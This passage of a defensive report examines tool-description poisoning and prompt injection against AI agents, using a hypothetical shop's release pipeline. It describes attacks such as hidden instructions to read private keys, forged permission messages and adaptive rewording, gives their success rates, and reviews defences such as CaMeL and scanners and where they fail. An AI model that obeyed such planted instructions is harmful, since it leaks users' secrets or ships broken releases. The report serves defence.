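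The main drawback of the delay is that it also holds back security fixes. For a week after a fix comes out, the shop runs a version with a known flaw, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw is. The staff therefore need a way to let urgent fixes through early. A person should approve each one after reading the maintainers' warning, because an attacker can easily label a malicious release as urgent.

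The rule also relies on someone else finding the attack during the week. If everyone had been waiting in March, LiteLLM's malware would not have crashed McMahon's machine, and only the companies and researchers who examine new uploads could have discovered it. They catch a lot, as the quick discovery of Karli's packages suggests. But malware that stays inactive for its first week could still infect users who wait, unless someone finds it by reading the code.

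### Scanning tool descriptions

Hashes and waiting periods don't help the shop decide whether to approve a tool description in the first place. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for this. It looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text, and descriptions over 500 characters. They ran it on the tools from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

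The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). The search for instructions detected all 20 scenarios. The other two checks added no detections and caused three of the nine false alarms, so the scanner would have done better in this test without them. Six of the false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately told the model to use a related tool. Some of the missed attacks put their instructions outside the description, where the scanner didn't check, and others used wording it didn't recognise. Attackers can also adapt to any filter once they know how it works.

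As with CodeScan, the false alarms become a problem when few tools in a large collection are poisoned. Let p be the share of tools that are poisoned, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of harmless tools that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a registry has 1,000 tools and 10 are poisoned. If the scanner's rates apply to individual tools, it flags about 4.4 of the poisoned ones (10 × 0.444) and 71.3 of the 990 harmless ones (990 × 0.072). Only about 6% of its alerts are correct, and it misses more than half of the poisoned tools. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, it could flag no more than about 0.45% of harmless tools.

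The calculation is only a rough guide, because the 44.4% is a share of attack scenarios, not of poisoned tools in circulation, and nobody knows how common such tools are. Even so, a reviewer who has dismissed fifteen false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alert without reading it.

The shop has an easier task than the registry. If its agent uses 20 tools, the scanner will probably raise one or two false alarms, and an employee can read the flagged descriptions in a few minutes. If the shop also stores hashes of those descriptions, nobody has to read them again until one changes.

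### Comparing a description with the code

A scanner that reads only a tool's description has to guess whether an unusual sentence belongs there. If the source code is available, a program can check whether the code does what the description claims. Song, Dai and Tao (2026) tested a two-step version of this check in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*. A language model first summarises what the code does, without seeing the description. It then compares the description with the summary and flags any action or requirement that the code doesn't support. For instance, the code of Invariant Labs' adding tool adds two numbers and contains nothing that requires the model to read a private key first.

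The researchers assembled 503 tools, 377 of them with malicious instructions in their descriptions. With Qwen3-14B, the best of the five small open models they tried, the method classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. It missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. (The paper's error analysis lists 16 missed attacks and 15 false alarms, which would be 4.2% and 11.9%.)

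Accuracy is a poor measure here because three-quarters of the tools were poisoned, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 75%. One rival detector caught every attack but also flagged 91.3% of the harmless tools. Another, PromptArmor, flagged only 1.6% of the harmless tools but missed 60.7% of the attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the rival detectors examined only the descriptions, but it does suggest that the code contains useful evidence.

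In the imaginary registry with 10 poisoned tools in 1,000, the method would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 126 false alarms, so only 7% of its alerts would be real, barely more than the simple scanner's 6%. The false alarm rate may be lower in practice. Song and colleagues attribute 14 of the 15 false alarms in their test to tools whose code only simulated what the description promised, and such tools should be less common among those people use.

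The accuracy of the check depends heavily on the model. Phi-4 flagged 31% of the harmless tools, and Vicuna-7B, an older model, classified only 23.1% of all tools correctly. In two cases, the malicious instructions disrupted Qwen3-14B itself, so it returned no usable verdict. The researchers counted both cases as errors. A real pipeline should reject a tool when the check gives no clear answer.

The method assumes that the code is trustworthy. It checks the description for claims that the code doesn't support, so it might miss harmful code that the description leaves out, such as the hidden copy in postmark-mcp. An attacker could also influence the summary by planting misleading comments in the code, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

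### Writing a new description from the code

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids false alarms by discarding the supplier's description and generating a new one from the code. The agent sees only the new description.

The program first finds the code that runs when an agent calls the tool and removes parts that the tool can never reach. This reduces the chance of describing features that the tool doesn't have. The program then deletes all comments, shortens long names and removes words of praise from them, so that an attacker has few places left to put a message. A language model writes a description from what remains. Finally, an agent tests the claims in this draft, and the program drops those that are false. The draft for one spreadsheet tool, for example, claimed that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried this, the tool returned an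 error, and the program corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues tested the new descriptions on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones, so replacing the descriptions did not make the tools harder to use. Many of the originals were poor, which helps explain the improvement. Seven of the 52 tools had no explanation of their inputs at all. With Gemini 3 Flash, a new description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds, and the shop would need one only when a tool's code changed.

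There is less evidence on security. The researchers ran the program on seven publicly known poisoned tools and found none of the malicious instructions or misleading praise in the new descriptions. They checked this by reading the text and did not run the attacks against an agent. But the program never copies the original description, so an instruction that appears only there cannot pass directly into the new one.

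Ye and colleagues also tested an attacker who rewrote the names in a tool's code to make the new description more appealing. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the altered tool over an otherwise identical one between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The rate did not rise steadily, and the researchers conclude that the defence holds up. But an attacker could publish only the version that scored 67.4%. That peak may be partly luck, and it is well below the rates above 90% that Dai and colleagues achieved by writing the descriptions themselves.

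Like the comparison method, TRUSTDESC needs the source code and assumes that the code isn't malicious. It currently handles only tools written in Python or TypeScript. Ye and colleagues had to drop eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because these were remote or required paid accounts. TRUSTDESC couldn't be used on the shop's bug tracker either, because the tracker's maker runs the server and the shop can't inspect the code. The staff could still give the model their own description of the tracker instead of the maker's, but they would have to trust that the tool behaves as described.

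## Limiting what a poisoned component can do

No check catches every poisoned component, so staff should assume that some will get through and limit the damage those components can do.

### A small risk, repeated every night

Even a model that rarely follows malicious instructions needs such limits. Claude Opus 4.8 followed them in 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's valid trials. Suppose a poisoned component stays in the shop's pipeline, and the attack has an independent 1.5% chance of succeeding in each run. The chance of at least one success in n runs is

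1 − (1 − 0.015)^n

For 100 runs, or a little over three months of nightly tests, this comes to 78%. At Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4%, it would be 33% after 100 runs and 77% after a year.

Real runs are not independent. In Shaikh and Montaruli's repeat trials, an attack that worked once on a given model and framework usually worked again. In the extreme case, 1.5% of attacks would work every night and the rest would never work. A shop facing a single unchanging attack would then probably be safe, but if that attack was among the 1.5%, it would succeed every night.

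An attacker can also keep changing the wording. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent in which the attacker adapted to the model. The success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula for independent attempts gives about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so it again overstates the risk.

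### Permissions, credentials and isolation

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. The shop's pipeline breaks this principle. One machine installs the packages, runs the tests, holds the publishing key and executes the agent's commands, so a single bad package can reach everything.

The shop can split the work into isolated jobs. Each job runs on a fresh machine that is discarded when the job ends, and passes on only a few named files. A package in the test job then can't read the publishing key or edit the prompt template. The jobs must not share a cache, because the TanStack attack reached the release job through altered packages in a shared cache.

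Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later. A service issues them when a job starts, and they expire within minutes. If Cline had used such credentials, any stolen before it shut down its vulnerable job would have expired by the time somebody published the unauthorised release eight days later. But malware can still use a credential while the job is running, as it did at TanStack.

Restricting network access limits each job to a list of allowed addresses. This would have stopped Codecov's altered script from sending secrets to an unfamiliar server, but it would not have stopped the Nx malware from posting stolen data to GitHub in a job that was allowed to use GitHub.

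Finally, the shop can separate reading from acting by giving no tools to the model that reads untrusted text and making the programs with tools accept only a few fixed answers from it. Narisetty and colleagues trace this principle to a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977, in which a program that has read untrusted data may not authorise a sensitive action.

Ordinary programs should enforce all these limits, since a model that has accepted an injected instruction may ignore limits written in its prompt. One such program, Progent, checks every tool call against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on part of AgentDojo with a small open model. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, written to get around Progent, succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from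 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers tried only one kind of adaptive attack and warn that a stronger one might succeed.

### The shop's pipeline, rebuilt

With these measures, the nightly run could consist of six jobs.

| Job | What it does | Credentials | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Builds the website without the test-data library and records the hash of the result | None | Package registry |
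| Test | Tests a copy of the website and saves the results | Password to a temporary database with no customer data | Registry during installation, then only the database |
| Count | Computes the pass rate from the results file | None | None |
| Judge | Gives the model the test summary and accepts one of three answers: no objection, hold, or test again | Key for the model, with a spending limit | Model provider |
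| Report | Files a bug in one fixed project | Token that can only create bugs | Bug tracker |
| Publish | Publishes the built website if its hash matches, the count passes and the model has no objection | Publishing credential that expires after ten minutes | Web host |

The test-data library can no longer alter the website that customers receive or steal the key for publishing it. The tracker's description never reaches the model, because an ordinary program files the bugs. An instruction hidden in an error message can at most change which of the three answers the model gives. The new setup is less convenient for the shop, because the model can no longer run repair commands and a broken test database has to wait until morning.

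Several harms remain. A malicious package that the website needs still becomes part of the build, where it could steal customers' card details. The test-data library can change the results file or leave out orders with two discount codes, and the broken checkout then passes. A misleading log can keep the model from objecting, or make it object every night and block all releases. The bug tracker's operator receives every report. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could also remove the restrictions, much as the October attacker removed LiteLLM's.

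### Confirmation, sandboxing and type checks

Shaikh and Montaruli point out that three features of agent frameworks do not examine descriptions, although they look like defences against poisoned ones.

| Feature | What it inspects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation, as in Agno | The proposed tool call, as a person sees it on screen | Why the model proposed the call, and any details that the screen leaves out |
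| Sandboxing, as in smolagents | Which files, programs and addresses the code tries to use | Poisoned text in the context, and misuse of permitted actions |
| Type checks, as in Pydantic AI | Whether each input has the right format | Whether the input is right |

Suppose a poisoned description makes the agent file the checkout bug under a project that nobody watches. The project's name is valid text, so it passes the type check. The sandbox allows the call because filing bugs is the tool's purpose. A person might approve the call too, unless they knew where checkout bugs belong.

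Confirmation also depends on the person's attention, which fades after many harmless requests. Warnings don't always help. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes 14 flagged cases in which only one warning correctly identified the injected data as the cause. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, which could have led a reviewer to the wrong decision. The shop would do better to save confirmation for rare decisions during working hours, such as publishing a release that the count has blocked.

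### Seven clients compared

The clients that connect models to MCP servers differ in how much they show their users. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven clients in November 2025 using four poisoned tools that tried to read secret files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script. They also rated each client's security features.

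| Client | Warnings about risky actions | Visibility of tool inputs | Sandboxing | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Yes | Partial | Unknown | Partial |
| Claude Code | Partial | Partial | Possible | Unknown |
| Cursor | No | Low | Possible | No |
| Cline | Yes | High | No | Yes |
| Continue | Partial | Partial | No | Partial |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Partial | Possible | Unknown |
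| Langflow | Partial | Low | No | No |

All four attacks worked on Cursor. The researchers judged Claude Desktop and Cline the most secure, although Cline would download and run a remote script when told to if the address did not look suspicious. They assessed sandboxing from documentation and did not test it. "Possible" means that a sandbox might exist or was available only in a paid version.

The ranking may partly reflect the models. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cline ran it alongside another model, while Cursor used its default model selection. Huang and colleagues attribute several successful defences to the model's refusals, so Cursor might have done better with Sonnet 4.5. The ratings for input visibility and logs are better evidence about the clients, but they describe versions that are now a year old. For an unattended pipeline like the shop's,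 logs matter more than warnings, because the staff can read the logs the next day.

### Two protections that arose by accident

Pydantic AI and AG2 owed their low attack success rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's study to features built for other purposes.

Attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded in 16.6% of trials, partly because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so registration failed before the model saw anything. This blocked the attack in 250 trials. Excluding those trials, attacks succeeded in 123 of 492, or 25.0%, which is close to the rate for most other frameworks. An attacker can avoid the protection by choosing a different name.

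AG2's attack success rate was only 4.6%, because its tool executor rarely completed the outgoing requests that the attacks needed, and none reached the attacker's server. In 24 of the 37 successful attacks, the agent read the file with the planted secret. In the other 13, it sent a call containing the attacker's address. The model still produced malicious calls, so a change to how AG2 executes them could bring the danger back. AG2 may also have blocked legitimate requests. In the shop, an attack could cause a false verdict or a misfiled bug without any request to an attacker's server.

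Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that other frameworks could deliberately adopt both restrictions. The restrictions would be useful, but neither stops a poisoned description from reaching the model and influencing its choices.

### Planning before reading

A more thorough approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model chooses actions based on the user's request and is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

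Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this leaves a gap. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. Instructions in the notes could make the model return an attacker's address. The agent would then follow the planned steps exactly but send the document to the attacker.

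CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where data comes from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the shop, the plan might look like this:

```
summary = read_test_summary()
serious = ask_quarantined_model("Is any failure serious?", summary)
if serious == "no":
    publish_website()
else:
    file_bug("checkout", summary)
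```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the summary carries the summary's tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. In the example with Bob, a policy could require a trusted address, or have the agent ask the user about an unknown one.

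Untrusted data can't add steps to the plan. If the test summary contained an instruction to delete the database, the system wouldn't carry it out, because the plan has no such step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity. It holds however persuasive the text is, because it doesn't depend on the quarantined model recognising an attack.

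CaMeL's protection depends on the inputs to the plan. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition, the plan may depend on the user's request and other trusted information, including tool descriptions. CaMeL therefore offers no protection if the privileged model reads a poisoned description, or if an attacker has edited the prompt template that serves as the request. The shop would have to write or approve every description itself. The interpreter and the tools' code must also be sound.

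### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and policies that require approval too often bring back user fatigue.

Strict policies can reduce task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks turned on. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without the policies, using several cooperating agents on a benchmark of industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop may therefore shrink as models get better at writing plans.

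### Successors in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the outsider a copy.

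The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent plans without seeing the data. In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no protection, so they were probably not a hard test for the newest models. The design's guarantee is stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL than the drop from 0.2% to 0.0%.

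Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. For example, CaMeL updates a variable's tags only when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether the change happens, an unchanged variable can reveal the secret while still carrying a public tag. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used computer-checked proofs to show that its tracking has no such gaps. An agent written in it resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

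Other successors include *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds checks on the plan before it runs, and *SPA* (2026), which keeps the restrictions on data in force from one request to the next. *SPA*'s approach would matter for an agent that stores untrusted bug reports in its memory.

### Can any agent be safe?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data doesn't solve the problem, because an agent often has to act on claims it can't check. Take the note in the shop's log claiming that the team has accepted the discount failures. If the note is genuine, the model should ship the new version. If an attacker wrote it, the model should not. Let p be the probability that the model ships after reading the note. When everything else it sees is also identical, p has to be the same in both cases:

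- If the note is false, the model wrongly ships with probability p.
- If the note is genuine, the model wrongly holds the release with probability 1 − p.

The two probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training can't change this, because the model has no information that distinguishes the cases.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an attacking model write emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was supposed to read messages but not send any. The attacking model could revise each email after seeing the assistant's response. It got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user had given permission.

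CaMeL would block this attack, since a plan for summarising emails contains no step for sending one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that such isolation would also make an agent ignore a genuine approval. This is a fair criticism of CaMeL's usefulness, but it doesn't refute its guarantee. CaMeL depends on a trusted request containing enough information to plan the task, whereas the impossibility argument applies when the right action depends on a claim that the agent can't verify and an attacker can imitate perfectly.

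Their theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it doesn't prove that indistinguishable cases exist in every system. The researchers say that a trusted way of checking the claim removes the problem. They plausibly predict that such cases will become more common as agents gain autonomy. The shop can avoid this case by keeping a list of accepted failures in its repository, where a colleague has to approve every change. The model can then ignore any note in the logs, provided the attacker can't alter the list.

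### Why false data still produces a false verdict

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover the choice between steps that are already in the plan. The shop's plan includes both publishing the website and filing a bug, and the answer about the test summary determines which happens. An attacker who changes that answer gets the broken checkout published without adding a step.

Researchers call this branch steering. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested it on agents that operate graphical programs. A fake button, for example, can lead such an agent down a harmful path that its plan allows. The attacks succeeded in 87.8% of cases against a version of CaMeL, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent. Their design, COBRA, fixes in advance which inputs and destinations each branch may use. It reduced the attack success rate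 to 0% and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks. COBRA would not stop the attack on the shop, however, because the publishing step would use the correct files and destination, and only the decision to publish would be wrong.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports that attacks using false data succeeded 49.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies. The attacks on CaMeL succeeded partly because the false data caused its quarantined model to extract the wrong values. Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack. This mode also tracks decisions, so an action that depends on an untrusted answer counts as untrusted.

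Strict mode would help little with the shop's release gate, which exists to act on test results. If the shop treated the results as untrusted and required a trusted basis for publishing, the interpreter would block good releases along with bad ones. If the shop declared the results trustworthy, the gate would publish good releases again, but a test-data library that never generated an order with two discount codes could still get the broken checkout published.

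## Who is responsible for preventing it

Several parties could stop a poisoned component from reaching the shop's release gate, but none of them sees the whole pipeline.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol authors | The protocol's rules, and reports of how they fail | What a client or server must do to comply |
| Framework developers | How their code passes tool descriptions to the model | Whether the code compares, checks or rejects descriptions |
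| Model providers | The context that customers send, but not the tools' code | How the model reacts to suspicious text |
| Registries | Uploaded files and the accounts behind them, but not what a remote server sends | Which packages and skills people can download |
| Package maintainers and server operators | Their own code and releases, but rarely how customers use them | What goes into a release, and who holds the keys |
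| Organisations that deploy the tools | Which tools they use and why, but rarely a remote tool's code | What they install, and with what permissions |

A framework is a good place to catch a changed tool description, because every description already passes through it. A model provider can train its model not to follow odd instructions, but it doesn't know which wording the shop's staff approved. Only the shop knows that its bug tracker should do nothing but file bugs.

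### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports of their findings with four organisations before publishing their study of agent frameworks. The organisations rejected all five.

| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP developer kit | A server can change a tool after the user approves it | The host application should review tool calls, since an attacker would control any notification |
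| LangChain, first report | The library does not check the authenticity of what servers send | The library is supposed to pass on the information unchanged |
| LangChain, second report | The library skips a check of tool inputs against their specification | The library works as intended |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | A server can alter a tool's specification | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
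| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Poisoned tools can influence the agent | Users should vet MCP servers as they would any other outside service |

The MCP maintainers are right that a warning sent by a malicious server would be worthless. But reviewing tool calls doesn't reveal that a description has changed, and nobody at the shop is awake to review them.

LangChain's second answer has some support in the current MCP specification, which makes servers responsible for validating tool inputs. A library that leaves this to them doesn't break the protocol's rules. Shaikh and Montaruli interpret LangChain's answer to the first report as passing responsibility to model providers. In the passage they quote, however, LangChain says only that the library is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation" and doesn't name a better one.

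Microsoft and deepset have a stronger case than the rejections alone suggest. MCP servers can run on the user's own machine, where the client starts them like any other program. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* notes that a malicious local server can already run any code. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their servers this way, so a real attacker in that position could have read the planted secret without tricking a model.

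This reasoning doesn't apply to remote servers. The shop's bug tracker runs on its maker's machines, and the maker can't execute code in the pipeline. A poisoned description would give the maker influence over the repair tool that it otherwise wouldn't have. Shaikh and Montaruli note that remote servers send descriptions in the same format, though they did not test any.

deepset did promise to explain the implications more clearly in its documentation. Microsoft's answer concerned AutoGen, which is a separate project from AG2, the community-run offshoot in the study's measurements.

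Shaikh and Montaruli describe an "accountability vacuum" in which those responsible for each layer point to another. The replies support this conclusion for the protocol and the frameworks, but they are weaker evidence about model providers because none of the five reports concerned a model. Some providers have evidently made their models much more resistant to these attacks, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that none guarantees this resistance in a contract, and an update could reduce it.

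### Can users vet what they install?

It is reasonable to expect the shop to vet its tools because it chose them, benefits from them, and can refuse to connect a server it doesn't trust. A framework developer can't know whether an instruction to use a sibling tool is legitimate for a particular customer, and a scanner strict enough to catch most attacks might block many harmless tools.

deepset's comparison with other outside services is less convincing. When a conventional program uses a payment service, a new sentence in the service's documentation doesn't change what the program does. A new sentence in a tool's description can change what an agent does.

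Users also have trouble seeing what they approve. Huang and colleagues found that five of the seven clients they tested did not check descriptions before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline showed all of a tool call's inputs in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values, so a stolen key could be outside the visible area.

Even a careful review can go out of date, because a server can change after it is approved. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration with a WhatsApp tool in which a malicious server presented harmless instructions at installation and switched to malicious ones after its second use. It also warns that an approved server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change.

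It is reasonable to expect the shop to decide whether to trust the tracker's maker, but not to reread every description each night. A program can check for changes by comparing hashes in a fraction of a second. The fairest division is for the client or framework to detect changes and for the shop to decide whether to accept them. LangChain and Haystack would then not have to judge whether any description is malicious, which is the task they have the best grounds for refusing. Until they provide the comparison, the shop has to build it.

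Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, which would put more responsibility on client developers. But they designed their study to compare clients, so it can't establish how much the model matters. Shaikh and Montaruli found that it mattered a great deal in their study. The two results are compatible, because a finished client such as Cline can add warnings and approval dialogs that a bare framework leaves to its users.

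### What the protocol now requires

Shaikh and Montaruli cite the first version of the MCP specification, from November 2024, as the current one. The project has since revised it several times, most recently on 28 July 2026, a few days after their experiment. In the specification, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation that developers can ignore if they have a good reason.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) places most of its requirements on servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool, and sanitise its outputs. These rules help honest developers avoid mistakes, but an attacker who runs the server can ignore them.

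Most of the protections on the client's side are recommendations:

- A person should always be able to refuse a tool call.
- The client should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the inputs to the user.
- It should validate a tool's results before passing them to the model, and log its use of tools.
- If two servers offer tools with the same name, it should distinguish them, for example by adding a server identifier to each name.

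Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional labels describing how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. This rule comes close to covering description poisoning, but it doesn't mention the description itself, where most of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks put their instructions. It also doesn't define "trusted", and the project's maintainers explained in March that the protocol lets each client decide how much weight to give annotations.

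A draft from shortly before the July release was broader and stricter. It called for distrust of "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" and required Model Context Protocol hosts to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. It also acknowledged that the protocol can't enforce these principles. An unattended pipeline like the shop's could comply only if advance consent counts, and that consent would be of little value if the tool later changed.

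Servers may change their list of tools over time. The July version forbids them to vary it between connections or as a side effect of other requests, which seems to rule out the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. But a client that keeps no record of earlier descriptions can't detect a violation. A server that announces changes should notify clients that have subscribed to them, but again the attacker controls the notification.

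The specification requires clients to reject some tools. A server can mark certain inputs to be copied into the headers of a web request, and clients that connect over the web must exclude any tool whose markings break the formatting rules. Checking the format of these markings is far easier than judging a sentence in ordinary language. The specification doesn't require clients to compare a tool's description with a saved copy, although that check is just as mechanical.

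For the July revision, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists stricter authorisation rules, such as forbidding clients to reuse credentials with a different authorisation server, but no new duty to check descriptions. Servers must now state how long a client may reuse a tool list before requesting it again. Clients that store the list for this purpose already have most of what they need to detect a change.

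Before the release, SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* said the revision would shift critical security responsibilities to developers and platform operators. That is fair for sessions, which the protocol no longer manages, but developers and operators were already responsible for tool descriptions. The project has a security group whose remit includes ways to verify that a Model Context Protocol server is what it claims to be, but proof of identity would not have stopped the tracker's real operator from changing a description.

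Shaikh and Montaruli want the specification to include pinned descriptions and a label that separates explanations from instructions. The label probably wouldn't help much on its own, because a malicious server would supply it, and a model might still follow an instruction labelled as an explanation.

### Guidance that binds nobody

The NSA published its paper in May 2026, mainly for US national security systems and defence companies. It recommends choosing actively maintained MCP projects, auditing their code, and running servers locally when they handle private data. It also advises organisations to sandbox tools, filter outgoing traffic, treat every tool's output as untrusted, and keep an inventory of their MCP tools and versions. The paper also suggests signing messages, though a malicious operator could sign a poisoned description.

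NSA offers this advice "as is", and the paper itself imposes no duty on the shop or framework developers. NSA concludes that MCP's security depends more on the discipline of the people who implement it than on guarantees in the protocol.

The current beta version of OWASP's list for MCP has tool poisoning as its third entry, MCP03. In a later entry on missing logs, OWASP recommends keeping detailed, tamper-proof records of tool calls and context changes.

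Microsoft's *MCP03* advises organisations to have a model scan all descriptions before deployment, keep a registry of approved tools with checksums or signatures, pin versions, and allow connections only to approved destinations. As in the company's answer about AutoGen, the work falls to whoever deploys the tools.

In December 2025, OWASP also released a list of the top ten risks for applications built on agents, developed with more than 100 experts and practitioners. The fourth entry covers the agentic supply chain, including components that an agent loads while it runs. OWASP (2025) cites an attack through GitHub's MCP server as an example of this risk. However, it lists the malicious prompt in Amazon Q under tool misuse, even though the prompt reached users through a compromised release. If a company assigned each entry to a different team, a case like this could easily go to the wrong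 one.

OWASP describes the list as practical guidance, and companies can ignore it unless a customer or contract requires it. The same is true of MITRE's entries on poisoned agent tools, which give defenders common names for attackers' methods.

Server publishers also limit which threats they will consider. HashiCorp makes Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, and offers an MCP server for it. Its *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns about tools that change after approval and malicious servers that override trusted ones, but excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model from its scope.

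### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, creates legal duties for hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market as part of a business, including free products. The company that sells a product under its own name is usually the manufacturer and carries most of the responsibility, even for components that others wrote.

Under Article 13, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they build third-party components into a product, so that these components don't compromise its security. This duty also covers open-source components that volunteers supply for free. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share the code for any fix it has developed. It must also keep a software bill of materials that lists at least the product's top-level dependencies.

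These duties are better suited to ordinary vulnerabilities than to poisoned releases. The regulation's introduction suggests checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether a public database lists known vulnerabilities in it. LiteLLM 1.107.0 would probably have passed both checks in the first hour after its release. A list of top-level dependencies also would not have included the copy of LiteLLM that McMahon's MCP plugin installed.

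The regulation takes effect in stages. This is the timetable in the text adopted in 2024:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including due diligence and the bill of materials |

So in December 2026, manufacturers have to report certain attacks but don't yet have to meet the due diligence rules. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, including those that could introduce malicious code into a product or a user's systems. A manufacturer that shipped a product containing LiteLLM's malicious October release would probably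 have had to report it.

Volunteers who publish open-source code outside any commercial activity have no duties under the regulation. A company that makes money from its open-source software can be a manufacturer with the full set of duties. LiteLLM's developer may well be one, since it sells an enterprise version. "Stewards" fall between these two groups. They are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. They need a security policy, must cooperate with the authorities and have limited reporting duties, but the authorities can't fine them.

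The shop may have no duties under the regulation, because an ordinary shopping website is not a product that customers install. If the shop also offered an app for download in the EU, it would probably be the app's manufacturer. Even then, the due diligence rule would not cover the test-data library, because the rule applies only to components that become part of the app. The regulation also defines software as computer code, so it is doubtful whether a tool description or a prompt template counts as a component.
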